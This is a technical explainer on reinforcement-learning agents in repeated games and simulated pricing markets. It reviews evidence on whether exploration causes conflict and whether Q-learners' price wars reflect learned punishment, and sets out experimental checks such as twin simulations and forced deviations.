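The gap between the network's values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as training exploration rose. The frozen policy still explored during the test at a temperature of 0.1, at which an agent with a gap of 0.05 picks the action it values less in 38 per cent of rounds. Some of the lost cooperation may therefore be due to this random play.

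Weng and Lee attribute the fall in cooperation at higher exploration to the shared network's limited information. The same pattern of neighbours' moves means different things early and late in training, because many early defections are random, but the network's inputs didn't distinguish the two stages. When they added the current temperature and the stage of training to those inputs, cooperation no longer fell as exploration rose.

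Splitting the population into ten groups, each with its own network, also stopped the steady decline. But cooperation was much lower to begin with, so the researchers had to lower the threshold for a collapse from 55 per cent cooperation with one network to 15 per cent with ten. Sharing a network therefore supported more cooperation but also made cooperation more sensitive to exploration.

These agents also made a single move against all four neighbours, so they could not punish one without punishing the other three. The study shows that exploration can reduce cooperation, but it provides little evidence about whether agents learn to retaliate.

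### Why the results disagree

| Study | Policies | Exploration in training | Effect of more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barfuss and Meylahn | Separate | Constant | Faster learning up to a point, then little cooperation |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Separate | Constant | Cooperation needs a higher discount |
| Bertrand and colleagues | One table for two agents | None or constant | Cooperation becomes less likely, then fails |
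| Kasberger and colleagues | Separate | Fades to zero | Less or more cooperation, depending on the game |
| Weng and Lee | One network for 900 agents | Fades to a low level | Less cooperation |

The first three studies agree that a small constant exploration rate ε lets agents learn what follows a defection, whereas a large one makes the partner's reply too unreliable to be worth taking into account.

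Exploration that fades works differently, because its errors are mostly gone by the time researchers measure cooperation. More of it in training can improve the agents' estimates without disturbing their later play. In the game with a payoff of 40 for mutual cooperation, raising the expected number of times each table entry was tried by chance from 20 to 1,000 increased cooperation from 55 to 85 per cent at a discount of 0.95. At a discount of 0.9, the same change reduced cooperation from 39 to about 20 per cent. Better estimates help cooperation only where the agents can discover a cooperative strategy worth keeping.

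The effect of sharing a policy also varies. Two agents that share one table change strategy at the same time, so they avoid the phase in which one cooperates and the other exploits it. When 900 agents in different surroundings share a network, that network also has to average over experiences that may call for different responses.

A higher learning rate lets more sampling error into the learned values because it gives each new piece of evidence more weight. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners with exact averages needed a low rate to cooperate. But in the more cooperative games that Kasberger and colleagues ran, about 70 per cent of Q-learners always defected at the lowest rate, 0.05, compared with about 20 per cent at higher rates. This is probably because exploration fades on a schedule, so a slow learner can stop exploring before its values have caught up and then keep whatever strategy it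 has reached.

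## Does a price war after a forced deviation prove that agents learned to punish?

If an experimenter overrides one agent's move to make it defect and the other agent defects in reply, the reply may not be learned punishment, even though it looks like it. In the shared-table example from Bertrand and colleagues, the rows that produced such a reply had not changed since training began.

Economists have studied this problem most closely, using Q-learners that set prices in simulated markets. A high price corresponds to cooperation, a low price to defection, and a price war to a run of mutual defection. Many economists define collusion as high prices that firms maintain through a scheme of reward and punishment, so under their definition agents collude only if they punish. Others require only high prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated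 Price Competition*, use "collusion" for any persistently high prices that learning algorithms reach without a designer intending it.

### One forced price cut

Much of the debate concerns an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It simulated two firms, each selling a product that costs 1 to make. If each firm charges whatever earns it most in a single period, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93, the monopoly price.

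If firms could charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price, the market would be a prisoner's dilemma, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel show in *Artificial Collusion* (2022). Each firm earns 0.338 when both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 when both charge the competitive price. If they charge different prices, the firm with the lower price earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

Each Q-learner chose one of 15 prices, ranging from 1.43 to 1.97, based on both firms' prices in the previous period. Its table therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 rows with 15 values in each. The discount factor was 0.95. Exploration was ε-greedy, and its rate decayed towards zero slowly enough for random choices alone to try each entry about 20 times. Training ended when neither agent's highest-valued price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods.

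Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs this way. On average, the agents earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought over competitive pricing.

The researchers then held the learned policies fixed, with exploration off, and forced one agent to cut its price for one period to the price that would maximize its profit in that period. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other agent responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the agent that was forced to cut its price earned less discounted profit than it would have without the cut.

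Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, and they had other evidence. Agents that cared little about the future priced much closer to the competitive level, as expected if only the threat of later losses keeps prices high. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Agents without memory also gained little, although spontaneous coupling can in principle keep memoryless learners' prices high.

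They also noted that after a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices below the level of the cut. They argued that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the prices were simply drifting back to where they had been.

### Price rises start price wars too

A price rise helps the other firm. If both firms charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.93, the other's profit for that period rises from 0.323 to 0.397. An agent that retaliated only against harm would have no reason to respond with a price cut. But *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. Some of the agents settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised departures from them.

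Epivent and Lambin accept that price wars after price rises are "admissible in equilibrium". Two firms can sustain a particular pair of prices by punishing any departure from it, including a price rise. These price wars therefore don't refute the punishment reading, but they make it less natural, because an observer can no longer say that the agents respond to being undercut.

Den Boer and colleagues showed that agents can produce the pattern of a cut, a reply and a return even when their policies don't form an equilibrium. Their example has two prices, so it translates directly into the prisoner's dilemma used here. Both agents cooperate unless A alone defected in the last round, in which case both defect. The experimenter forces A to defect in round 2.

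| Round | Moves (A, B) | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 (A forced) | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 |

The forced defection has the same effect on A's payoffs as it would against win-stay lose-shift, so it lowers A's discounted return if the discount factor is above one half. A never punishes B, although the result looks like mutual punishment that sustains cooperation. If B defected in every round, A would go on cooperating and B would earn 4 points a round instead of 3. Forcing B to defect would have revealed this, so the test should be run on both agents.

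Forced-deviation tests cover only the deviations the experimenter thinks of. Den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs of strategies when there were two prices, but with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits, which is too many to check.

Their simulations with two prices also suggest that agents often charge high prices without having reached an equilibrium that supports them. By the end of training, both agents charged the high price in about 75 per cent of periods, but only about 43 per cent of pairs had reached one of the two equilibria that include punishment, in which both agents use win-stay lose-shift or both use grim trigger.

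Other work shows that agents can pass the forced-deviation test without any means of retaliating. Courthoud's preliminary paper *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) used the same market but let each agent see only its own past prices. The agents still kept prices high, and when one departed from the high price, its own policy made the departure costly. Calvano and colleagues had similarly noticed that the agent they forced to cut its price often charged a low price in the next period too. Part of the loss after a forced cut can therefore come from the deviator's own policy.

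### Agents that meet a stranger

If an agent has learned a general rule for punishing price cuts, it should be able to use the rule against a new partner. Calvano and colleagues rematched agents from separate training runs, with exploration off but learning on. The profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. They concluded that coordination was almost entirely specific to the pair.

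The agents kept learning during this experiment, so it measured both what they already knew and what they could relearn. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn separated the two by switching learning off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that, in that study, agents paired from runs that differed only in their random numbers returned, on average, to competitive pricing. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each policy was too closely fitted to one partner.

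However, high prices survived rematching when each agent could see only its own last price. Such agents cannot retaliate because they do not see their rivals' prices. So neither high prices after rematching nor a price war after a forced deviation proves that agents learned to punish.

### What 1,024 frozen pairs did

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined these tests in an audit of 1,024 pairs of agents. They trained each pair in the same market for two million periods, then switched off both learning and exploration. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

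Calvano and colleagues had mostly reported averages, and den Boer and colleagues objected that an average can hide pairs that behave differently. The audit therefore counted individual pairs. After a forced cut, the other agent's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. After a forced rise to the monopoly price, the other agent's price fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. So both the original finding and Epivent and Lambin's held up.

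The audit then examined why prices return. When two policies are frozen and do not explore, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs of prices, so play must eventually enter a loop, which may be a single pair or a cycle of several. The audit traced the path from every starting point. In 914 pairs of agents, or 89 per cent, all 225 starting points led to the same loop, so these agents would have returned to their usual prices after any disturbance.

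Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar result, with prices returning from every starting point in 92 per cent of their sessions. They saw this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue instead that if prices would return whatever had happened, their return after a deviation is no sign that the agents are responding to cheating.

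To find out how much of this needs training, they ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of loops | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of starting points that lead to the main loop | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials in which prices returned after a forced deviation | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
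| Returns that ended at a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Tables that contain no strategy return after a forced deviation 70 per cent of the time, so a return alone is weak evidence that agents learned to punish. Training does make the return faster and more reliable, and prices usually end up higher.

But a single loop is not evidence against punishment either, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In each row, two agents follow the same rule without slips, with a discount factor of 0.9.

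| Rule followed by both agents | Loops | Can one agent gain by deviating from mutual cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | Yes, by defecting every round for 4 points |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | No |
| Grim trigger, one-round memory | 2 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | No |

A pair of unconditional cooperators and a pair of win-stay lose-shift players both return to mutual cooperation from any starting state, but only the second pair deters defection. Counting loops can't distinguish the pairs, so we need to check whether a deviation would increase the deviator's overall payoff.

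### Why the other agent cuts its price

The audit explains the return better than it explains the price cut before it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that rows for unusual prices hold starting values or the results of a few trials. The starting values suggest how such rows could produce a price war.

Calvano and colleagues set each price's starting value to what that price would earn against a rival choosing at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that the best price against such a rival is 1.58. An agent would therefore charge 1.58 in any row of its value table where it had learned nothing. If a forced deviation takes two agents from 1.78 into such a row, the price falls by 11 per cent, even though neither agent has learned to punish.

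The same explanation covers the price wars that follow price rises, since a rise, like a cut, takes the agents into an unfamiliar row. It also covers overshooting, such as a drop to 1.58 after a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.74.

That probably doesn't explain the whole fall in price. The other agent's price fell to about 1.54 in the original experiment and about 1.47 in the audit, both below 1.58. Most rows had also received some training, though much of it came while the partner was still choosing largely at random. The rest of the fall could be learned punishment, or it could also come from poorly trained rows.

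### Tests with new partners

The audit also rematched its frozen agents at random, 2,000 times. The collusion index fell 80 per cent, from 0.669 to 0.134, and the average price dropped from about 1.78 to 1.53. In 7.4 per cent of the new pairs, prices were below the competitive level.

Two agents might fail together because each is trying to keep a different price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by matching agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index still fell to 0.138. The agents lacked a shared way to return to the high price from other starting points.

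This shows that the agents did not learn a general rule for keeping prices high with any partner, but the original pair could still be punishing each other's deviations. A rule that punishes effectively can still depend on the partner having a compatible way of ending the punishment, as the mismatch between contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift showed.

Another test paired each frozen agent with a hand-written grim punisher, which charges the cooperative price until the agent defects and the competitive price from then on. If the starting prices are random, the first one may count as a defection, and the punisher then charges the competitive price throughout. The audit therefore started play at the cooperative price. Even so, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents, or 77 per cent, undercut the punisher within four periods and never returned to cooperation.

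The audit takes this as evidence that the agents have no working model of their opponent. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence about whether they learned to punish. A frozen agent can't learn that its new opponent is a punisher, and it remembers only one period. An agent that defended the price it shared with its old partner might still undercut the punisher because the punisher's price was unfamiliar. The result mainly shows that the learned policies generalise badly.

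The agents' tables could hold clear punishment rules, but training didn't produce them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested what the tables could hold by writing two such rules by hand into tables of the same size. Under the first, an agent charged the competitive price whenever its rival's last price had been below a threshold. When the rival undercut for five periods, the agent punished it for exactly five periods and then stopped. Under the second, the agent used its own last price as a record that punishment had begun, and it never stopped punishing.

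### The deviation that pays

When the audit repeated the original test, a one-period price cut lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, the agent that cut its price gained 0.035 in that period and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

However, the forced agent returns to its old policy after one period, and an agent looking for the most profitable deviation doesn't have to. Once its partner's policy is frozen, finding the best plan is a single-agent problem with 225 states. The audit solved it exactly by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each price in each state, taking into account all of the partner's later reactions.

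The best plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the learned policy on average, and up to 93.7 per cent more. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

A longer deviation can be profitable when a short one isn't. In an invented example, two agents both charge 1.78, then one cuts its price to 1.62 and stays there. Following its table, the partner responds to the first cut by charging 1.54. But the price in the next row, which it hardly ever reached in training, is 1.82, and it charges 1.82 again after that.

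| Period | Deviator's price | Partner's price | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 0.239 |
| 3 onwards | 1.62 | 1.82 | 0.372 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the deviator earns about 13 per cent more in total than if it had stayed at 1.78. In the one-period test, it would have returned to its old policy in period 2. If that policy had also set 1.54, it would have earned 0.250 and lost more than it had gained by deviating. It would not have learned that the partner's punishment lasts only one period, after which the deviator can profit.

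An agent can learn such plans. Courthoud froze one agent and retrained the other against it. If the pair had been keeping prices high, the retrained agent learned to exploit its partner with a deviation more complex than a single price cut, but it found no better strategy if the pair had been pricing competitively.

The audit's result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Calvano and colleagues reported that both agents were playing a best response at the prices they actually reached in about half of the sessions, and that the average shortfall was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation let an agent change one price and then assumed it would return to its own policy. The original method fits their reading because it solved a set of linear equations, and allowing for the best choice in every later period would make the equations non-linear.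 But Calvano and colleagues say they compared each agent's strategy with the best response to its rival's strategy. If they did allow for the best choice in every later period, the two studies disagree about how well the agents had learned.

Differences in training could explain some of the gap. The audit stopped training after a fixed number of periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas the original experiment ran without restarts until the policies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original rules. A one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent on average. More thorough training seems to reduce the gain from deviating, though five pairs are too few to say by how much.

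According to the audit, high prices last because the agents have stopped trying the deviations that would be profitable. The Q-learners in Kasberger and colleagues' third game kept playing win-stay lose-shift for a similar reason. In both cases, the agents' estimates are accurate for the actions they usually take but wrong for those they have stopped trying.

### How much of the punishment reading survives?

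Calvano and his co-authors returned to the question in a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the paper classifies the collusion in the 2020 experiment as genuine because the agents responded to forced price cuts and because prices depend on the discount factor. It contrasts this collusion with the spurious high prices that agents reach when their starting values are too optimistic.

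The audit accepts that the response deters a one-period price cut, but calls the deterrence incomplete. A punishment can be imperfect and still count as one. Members of real cartels can also gain by deviating if they plan carefully enough, and computing the best plan here requires knowing the partner's whole table. However, an average gain of 10 to 17 per cent is large, and Courthoud's retrained agents learned to exploit their partners without seeing the partner's table.

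The disagreement is partly about what "learned to punish" means. Most of these agents punish in the sense that their price cuts make one kind of deviation unprofitable. But the price war doesn't show that training produced those cuts because they deter deviations, since poorly trained rows of the Q-table could produce a similar fall in prices.

The audit is also limited to one learning method, one model of demand and one discount factor. Its main results come from a single grid of 15 prices. Its argument about loops applies only to policies with a finite number of states and no randomness.

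One of its supporting results is doubtful. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso predicted that a finer grid would spread exploration more thinly and weaken coordination, and the collusion index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. But with 100 prices a table has a million entries, so two million periods of training allow only two updates per entry on average. An index of 0.24 means a price of about 1.58, which is also the best price against a random rival. Nearly all the pairs ended up there, with hardly any variation. Most likely, these agents had barely moved from their starting values. When Calvano and colleagues trained agents with 100 prices until their policies were stable, the agents still gained 70 per cent of the extra monopoly profit, compared with roughly 37 per cent at an index of 0.24.

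Agents that use neural networks may behave differently, because an update for one pair of prices also changes their response to similar pairs. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained 100 pairs of such agents in the same market, with a continuous range of prices. By 50,000 periods, 36 per cent of the one-period price cuts that Frick tested were unprofitable. In those cases, the other agent responded with low prices for one period, then gradually raised them again. When Frick repeated these unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83 per cent remained unprofitable.

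The 36 per cent of price cuts that were unprofitable were not necessarily punished. A cut gains little when prices are competitive, so it can be unprofitable without any punishment. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 per cent of cuts were already unprofitable. The share then fell to 29 per cent before rising to 36. Frick also shows the average pattern of punishment only for unprofitable cuts. This selection makes a price war likely to appear, because the most obvious reason for a cut to lose money is that the other agent lowered its price. The average profit gain was about 30 per cent, lower than the 40 per cent that Frick gives for pricing at random.

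One of Frick's examples looks more like a response to what happened than anything in the audit does. In that run, prices could settle at either of two levels. After a small deviation, the agents gradually returned to the high level, but after a large one they ended up near the competitive price. The final price therefore depended on the size of the deviation, which could not happen if prices always returned to the same level. Frick tests deviations of one or five periods and leaves rematching to future work, so we don't know whether these agents would keep prices high with an unfamiliar opponent or whether a longer plan could exploit them.

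## How can an experimenter check whether exploration started the conflict?

A forced deviation shows how an agent responds to a defection. To find out whether a conflict in the original run began with a random move, the experimenter needs records of that run, or a way to rerun it with one move changed.

### Flagging the random moves

For every action, the log should record what the policy prescribed, whether the exploration rule chose the action, and what the agent played. An exploratory defection is a defection chosen by the exploration rule in a round where the policy prescribed cooperation. An exploration flag alone is not enough to identify one, because half of the random draws pick the move that the policy prescribed anyway.

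The experimenter can then align all of A's exploratory defections at round 0 and average what B does next. The comparison group is the rounds in which A's policy also prescribed cooperation and A also explored, but the random draw was cooperation. Because the draw doesn't depend on the history, the two groups differ systematically only in A's move, so an ordinary log contains a randomised experiment. For two frozen tit-for-tat players with ε = 0.1, the comparison would give these results.

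| Rounds after A's random move | B defects, if A drew defection | B defects, if A drew cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 69% | 31% |

In the even-numbered rounds, A's own moves differ in the same way, because A copies B.

Working backwards from a conflict is much less reliable. When two agents both have a policy of cooperating, 64 per cent of ten-round stretches still contain at least one exploratory defection. An experimenter who searches the ten rounds before each conflict will therefore usually find one, even if something else caused the conflict.

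Flags also cannot show why B reacted. The memoryless Q-learners, for example, reacted only to their lower payoffs. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "alter-exploration problem" for agents adapting too abruptly to each other's exploratory actions. A training log mixes such policy changes with replies that the policy already prescribed, but freezing the policies leaves only the replies.

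### Running the history again without one defection

In a twin simulation, the experimenter saves the state of the game just before an exploratory defection, then runs the game twice from that point with the same random numbers. One run keeps the defection and the other replaces it with cooperation. Physicists call a similar method damage spreading, and *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) applied it to a population of players on a grid, counting the players whose strategies differed between the two copies.

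Here, two tit-for-tat players with frozen policies cooperate until A explores in round 1 and randomly defects. In round 5, A explores again, and the random action is to cooperate.

| Round | Original run (A, B) | Twin (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | C, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, C |
| 3 | D, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C |
| 5 (A explores) | C, C | C, C |

Only one move differs in each round, and the players take turns carrying the difference. It ends when the player whose turn it is to carry it explores, because that player then makes the same random move in both runs. (If the draw had been a defection, both runs would have continued in conflict, but because of the new defection.) With ε = 0.1, the difference survives each round with probability 0.9, so the expected number of further rounds that differ is

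0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

In the first round and each of these rounds, one player defects in the original run but cooperates in the twin, so the pair together scores 2 points less in the original. An exploratory defection therefore lowers their combined score by 20 points on average.

Half of the differences between twins end within six rounds, but one in ten lasts for 22 or more, so the experimenter should average over many exploratory defections. With 100 pairs of twins, the standard error is about one round. Without shared random numbers, comparing defections over the next 100 rounds would take about 18 times as many runs for the same precision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that shared random numbers cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold for some disease models.

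Both runs can start from the same seed and still use different random numbers for the same decision. Most programs take random numbers in order from a single sequence. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) that an intervention that adds or removes one draw shifts every later draw to a different purpose. If the code that makes A cooperate skips the draw for A's action, the runs soon become unrelated. Two unrelated tit-for-tat runs differ in 75 per cent of rounds, so over 1,000 rounds the experimenter would count about 750 differences instead of nine and attribute them all to one defection.

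The remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "agent A, round 7, whether to explore". Skipping one draw then leaves the others unchanged. To catch mistakes, the experimenter can run a placebo test, using the same code to replace the defection with a defection, which should change nothing. Buffalo and his co-authors warn that passing this test does not prove that the numbers are aligned. In *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for diagnosing the failures of language-model agents, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a program that repeats every recorded action before any intervention and confirms that each observation matches the original.

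A twin simulation measures how much one defection mattered, which is different from whether the conflict would have happened anyway. Two players using grim trigger with a one-round memory stay at war for 400 rounds on average. But if the experimenter removes the defection that started the war, the runs differ for only about ten further rounds, because the twin soon has an exploratory defection of its own. The count for tit-for-tat is also about nine, so similar counts can come from very different feuds. (For win-stay lose-shift, it is 1.2.)

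The effect may pass through the environment instead of the partner. In the game where any defection ruins the environment, the lost points would show up in a twin simulation even if the partner never retaliated. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to separate the two routes. In one example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. Changing one decision would have given the treatment an 82 per cent chance of success. About 46 per cent of that effect passed through the later decisions of the clinician and the assistant, and the rest through the patient's condition. In a feud, only the part of the effect that passes through the partner's decisions can be retaliation.

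### Switching exploration off and forcing one defection

Researchers often test agents without the randomness they trained with. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) describe it as common practice to learn a random policy and deploy only its deterministic version. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn that the rewards an agent collects while learning and those its fixed policy would earn measure very different things. If a conflict disappears when the experimenter both freezes the policies and switches exploration off, either learning or exploration could have caused it. The experimenter can then test exploration alone by switching it back on while the policies stay frozen.

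The quiet test also reveals little about how the agents would handle an accident. The table gives each agent's points per round when both follow the same rule.

| Rule | Exploration off, starting in peace | Exploration off, after one forced defection | Exploration on, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 2.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2, for ever | 2.00 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1, for ever | 1.15 |
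| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 1 for one round, then 3 | 2.73 |

With exploration off, all four pairs look equally peaceful. Two tit-for-tat players would keep cooperating indefinitely, even though any accidental defection would start a cycle of retaliation that neither can end. An experimenter can reveal this immediately by forcing one defection.

Two tit-for-tat players that begin with mutual defection never leave it when exploration is off, so the same frozen policies can score 3 points or 1 depending on the starting point. The experimenter should therefore run the test from each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

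Forcing a single defection can miss a retaliation cycle that takes two defections to start. Suppose both agents ignore one defection but defect forever once their partner has defected twice in a row. They pass both the test with exploration off and the test with one forced defection. But at ε = 0.1, one of them will defect twice in a row by accident after about 210 rounds on average, which ends cooperation permanently. Forcing two defections in a row would expose the rule. As the forced price cuts showed, a hostile reply may also come from a poorly trained row of the table, so this test shows what the agents do after an accident but not why they learned to do it.

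Pairs from different training runs may also have learned different rules. If half the pairs use tit-for-tat and half use win-stay lose-shift, mutual cooperation at ε = 0.1 averages 53 per cent, which is not close to the rate for either group. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting individual runs. They also say that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed.

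### Changing the exploration rate during the test

If exploration causes the conflict, changing ε with the policies frozen should change the conflict predictably. For agents that remember one round, the experimenter can read the policy from the table, or force each of the four outcomes and record the replies. The Markov chain used earlier for tit-for-tat then predicts how often both agents cooperate.

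| Rule followed by both agents | ε = 0, starting in peace | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 99% | 90% | 81% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% | 98% | 82% | 67% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Grim trigger, one-round memory | 100% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |

If the results match the predicted curve, that is good evidence that random moves and fixed replies are enough to explain the conflict. A mismatch suggests that the agents respond to something the prediction left out, such as earlier rounds.

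More exploration does not always reduce cooperation. An experimenter who tested tit-for-tat players at exploration rates (ε) of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 would see no change in cooperation and might conclude that exploration was not the cause of conflict, even though every conflict began with a random move. The exploration rate does change the number of conflicts and how long they last. In 1,000 rounds, the tit-for-tat pair has about 24 conflicts at ε = 0.1, lasting 31 rounds on average, and between two and three at ε = 0.01, lasting about 300. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the frequency and duration of conflicts separately.

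Tests at low exploration rates also need to be long. At ε = 0.001, 82 per cent of 200-round tests that start in peace would contain no exploratory defection, so most of them would give results like those in the column for ε = 0.

Varying exploration during training, as Weng and Lee did, is a different experiment because it changes which policies the agents learn. Suppose a pair of agents trained at ε = 0.1 learns win-stay lose-shift, while a pair trained at 0.3, where that rule can no longer sustain itself, learns to always defect. Testing both pairs at both rates would give these shares of mutual cooperation.

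| | Tested at ε = 0.1 | Tested at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 82% | 54% |
| Trained at ε = 0.3 | 0.25% | 2.25% |

When the exploration rate is raised in both training and the test, cooperation falls from 82 to about 2 per cent. Accidents explain the fall from 82 to 54 per cent, and the change in policy explains the rest. For the agents that learned to defect, more exploration in the test slightly increases cooperation. An experimenter who only raised both rates together might attribute the whole fall to accidents.

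Another way to separate the two effects is to have agents evaluate exploratory actions without playing them. *Feature Selection as a Multiagent Coordination Problem* (2016) uses a method called CLEAN rewards, in which every agent plays the action it values most and then privately calculates the reward an exploratory action would have brought. Partners never see a random move, so exploration cannot start a retaliation cycle during training. But in a repeated game, the calculation covers only the immediate reward. A defection tested this way always looks 1 point better than cooperation because the partner cannot respond to it.

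### When the policy itself is random

All these checks assume that the program first chooses a move and then sometimes overrides it. Many learning methods instead produce a probability for each move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exploration is built into a random policy, whereas a deterministic policy usually gets it from external noise. If a policy cooperates with probability 0.95 after mutual cooperation, no flag can mark the 5 per cent of moves that are defections as accidents. They could be leftover exploration, or the agent could have learned that defecting occasionally increases its reward.

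Turning off the randomness doesn't settle whether exploration started the conflict, because it creates a different policy. Generous tit-for-tat retaliates against a defection with probability 2/3. Its deterministic version always takes the likelier action, so it retaliates every time and becomes plain tit-for-tat. A pair that would have ended a cycle of retaliation after two retaliations on average now never ends it. Turning off the randomness makes more sense for the policies in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which consist of a deterministic policy with noise added.

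The result of a twin simulation can also depend on how the program uses random numbers to choose moves. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.95 if its partner has just cooperated and 0.05 if its partner has just defected. Its play is statistically identical to tit-for-tat with ε = 0.1, but a program can produce it in more than one way. It could draw a number between 0 and 1 and cooperate if the number is below the required probability. The twins then differ for nine further rounds on average, as before. Or it could copy the partner's last move and reverse the result with probability 0.05. Each reversal then happens in both twins at once, so they stay different for ever.

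Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several models of the noise can fit the same behaviour but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. They choose between models by adding an assumption about how the noise works. Physicists had the same difficulty with damage spreading. The review *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* notes that if damage spreading reflected a property of the system itself, it should not depend on the details of the algorithm. *An Objective Definition of Damage Spreading* argues against picking one of many physically equivalent procedures at random.

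Comparing averages avoids the problem. In both programs, the original run has on average nine more later defections than its twin. The second program gives the same average because the two runs keep exchanging the extra defection, so most of the later differences cancel out. The experimenter can therefore force a defection, continue many times with fresh random numbers, do the same after forced cooperation, and compare the average number of defections.

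Published methods take a similar approach. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a procedure that returns to a point before the action in question and simulates forward many times. In *MAGIC* (2026), simulations of the actual action and its alternatives start from the same state, and all agents then respond with their current policies. These simulations use a learned model of the environment, so errors in the model can distort the measured effect.

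An experimenter who replaces a move should compare the new runs with replays of the original move, not with the original log. Suppose an experimenter picks out a tit-for-tat feud that lasted 60 rounds, replaces the opening defection and finds much less conflict in the new runs. Some of that improvement would have appeared anyway, because repeating the same defection with fresh random numbers gives feuds of about 31 rounds on average. Canale and Soulis correct for this by replaying the agent's original action five times and subtracting its success rate from that of the replacement.

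Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, finds a related problem when searching a whole run for the decisive step. Resampling an early, irrelevant action also resamples every later one, including the action that mattered, so the early action seems to have an effect. Shah therefore blames the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome. This rule suits a failure that becomes irreversible at some step, such as when a refund is paid. Two tit-for-tat players never reach such a step, because another random move can always end their retaliation, so it is safer to compare forced defection with forced cooperation in the same round.

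## How can an experimenter check whether ongoing learning sustains the conflict?

The checks for exploration mostly keep the policies frozen, but a test of learning has to let them change. The experimenter first saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of both agents and the game at one moment of training. The experimenter then continues play from that copy four times, once for each combination of learning on or off and exploration on or off. Each run starts as if both agents had just cooperated, so that earlier conflict does not carry over.

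### Four runs from one checkpoint

| Explanation | Learning on, exploration on | Learning on, exploration off | Learning off, exploration on | Learning off, exploration off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
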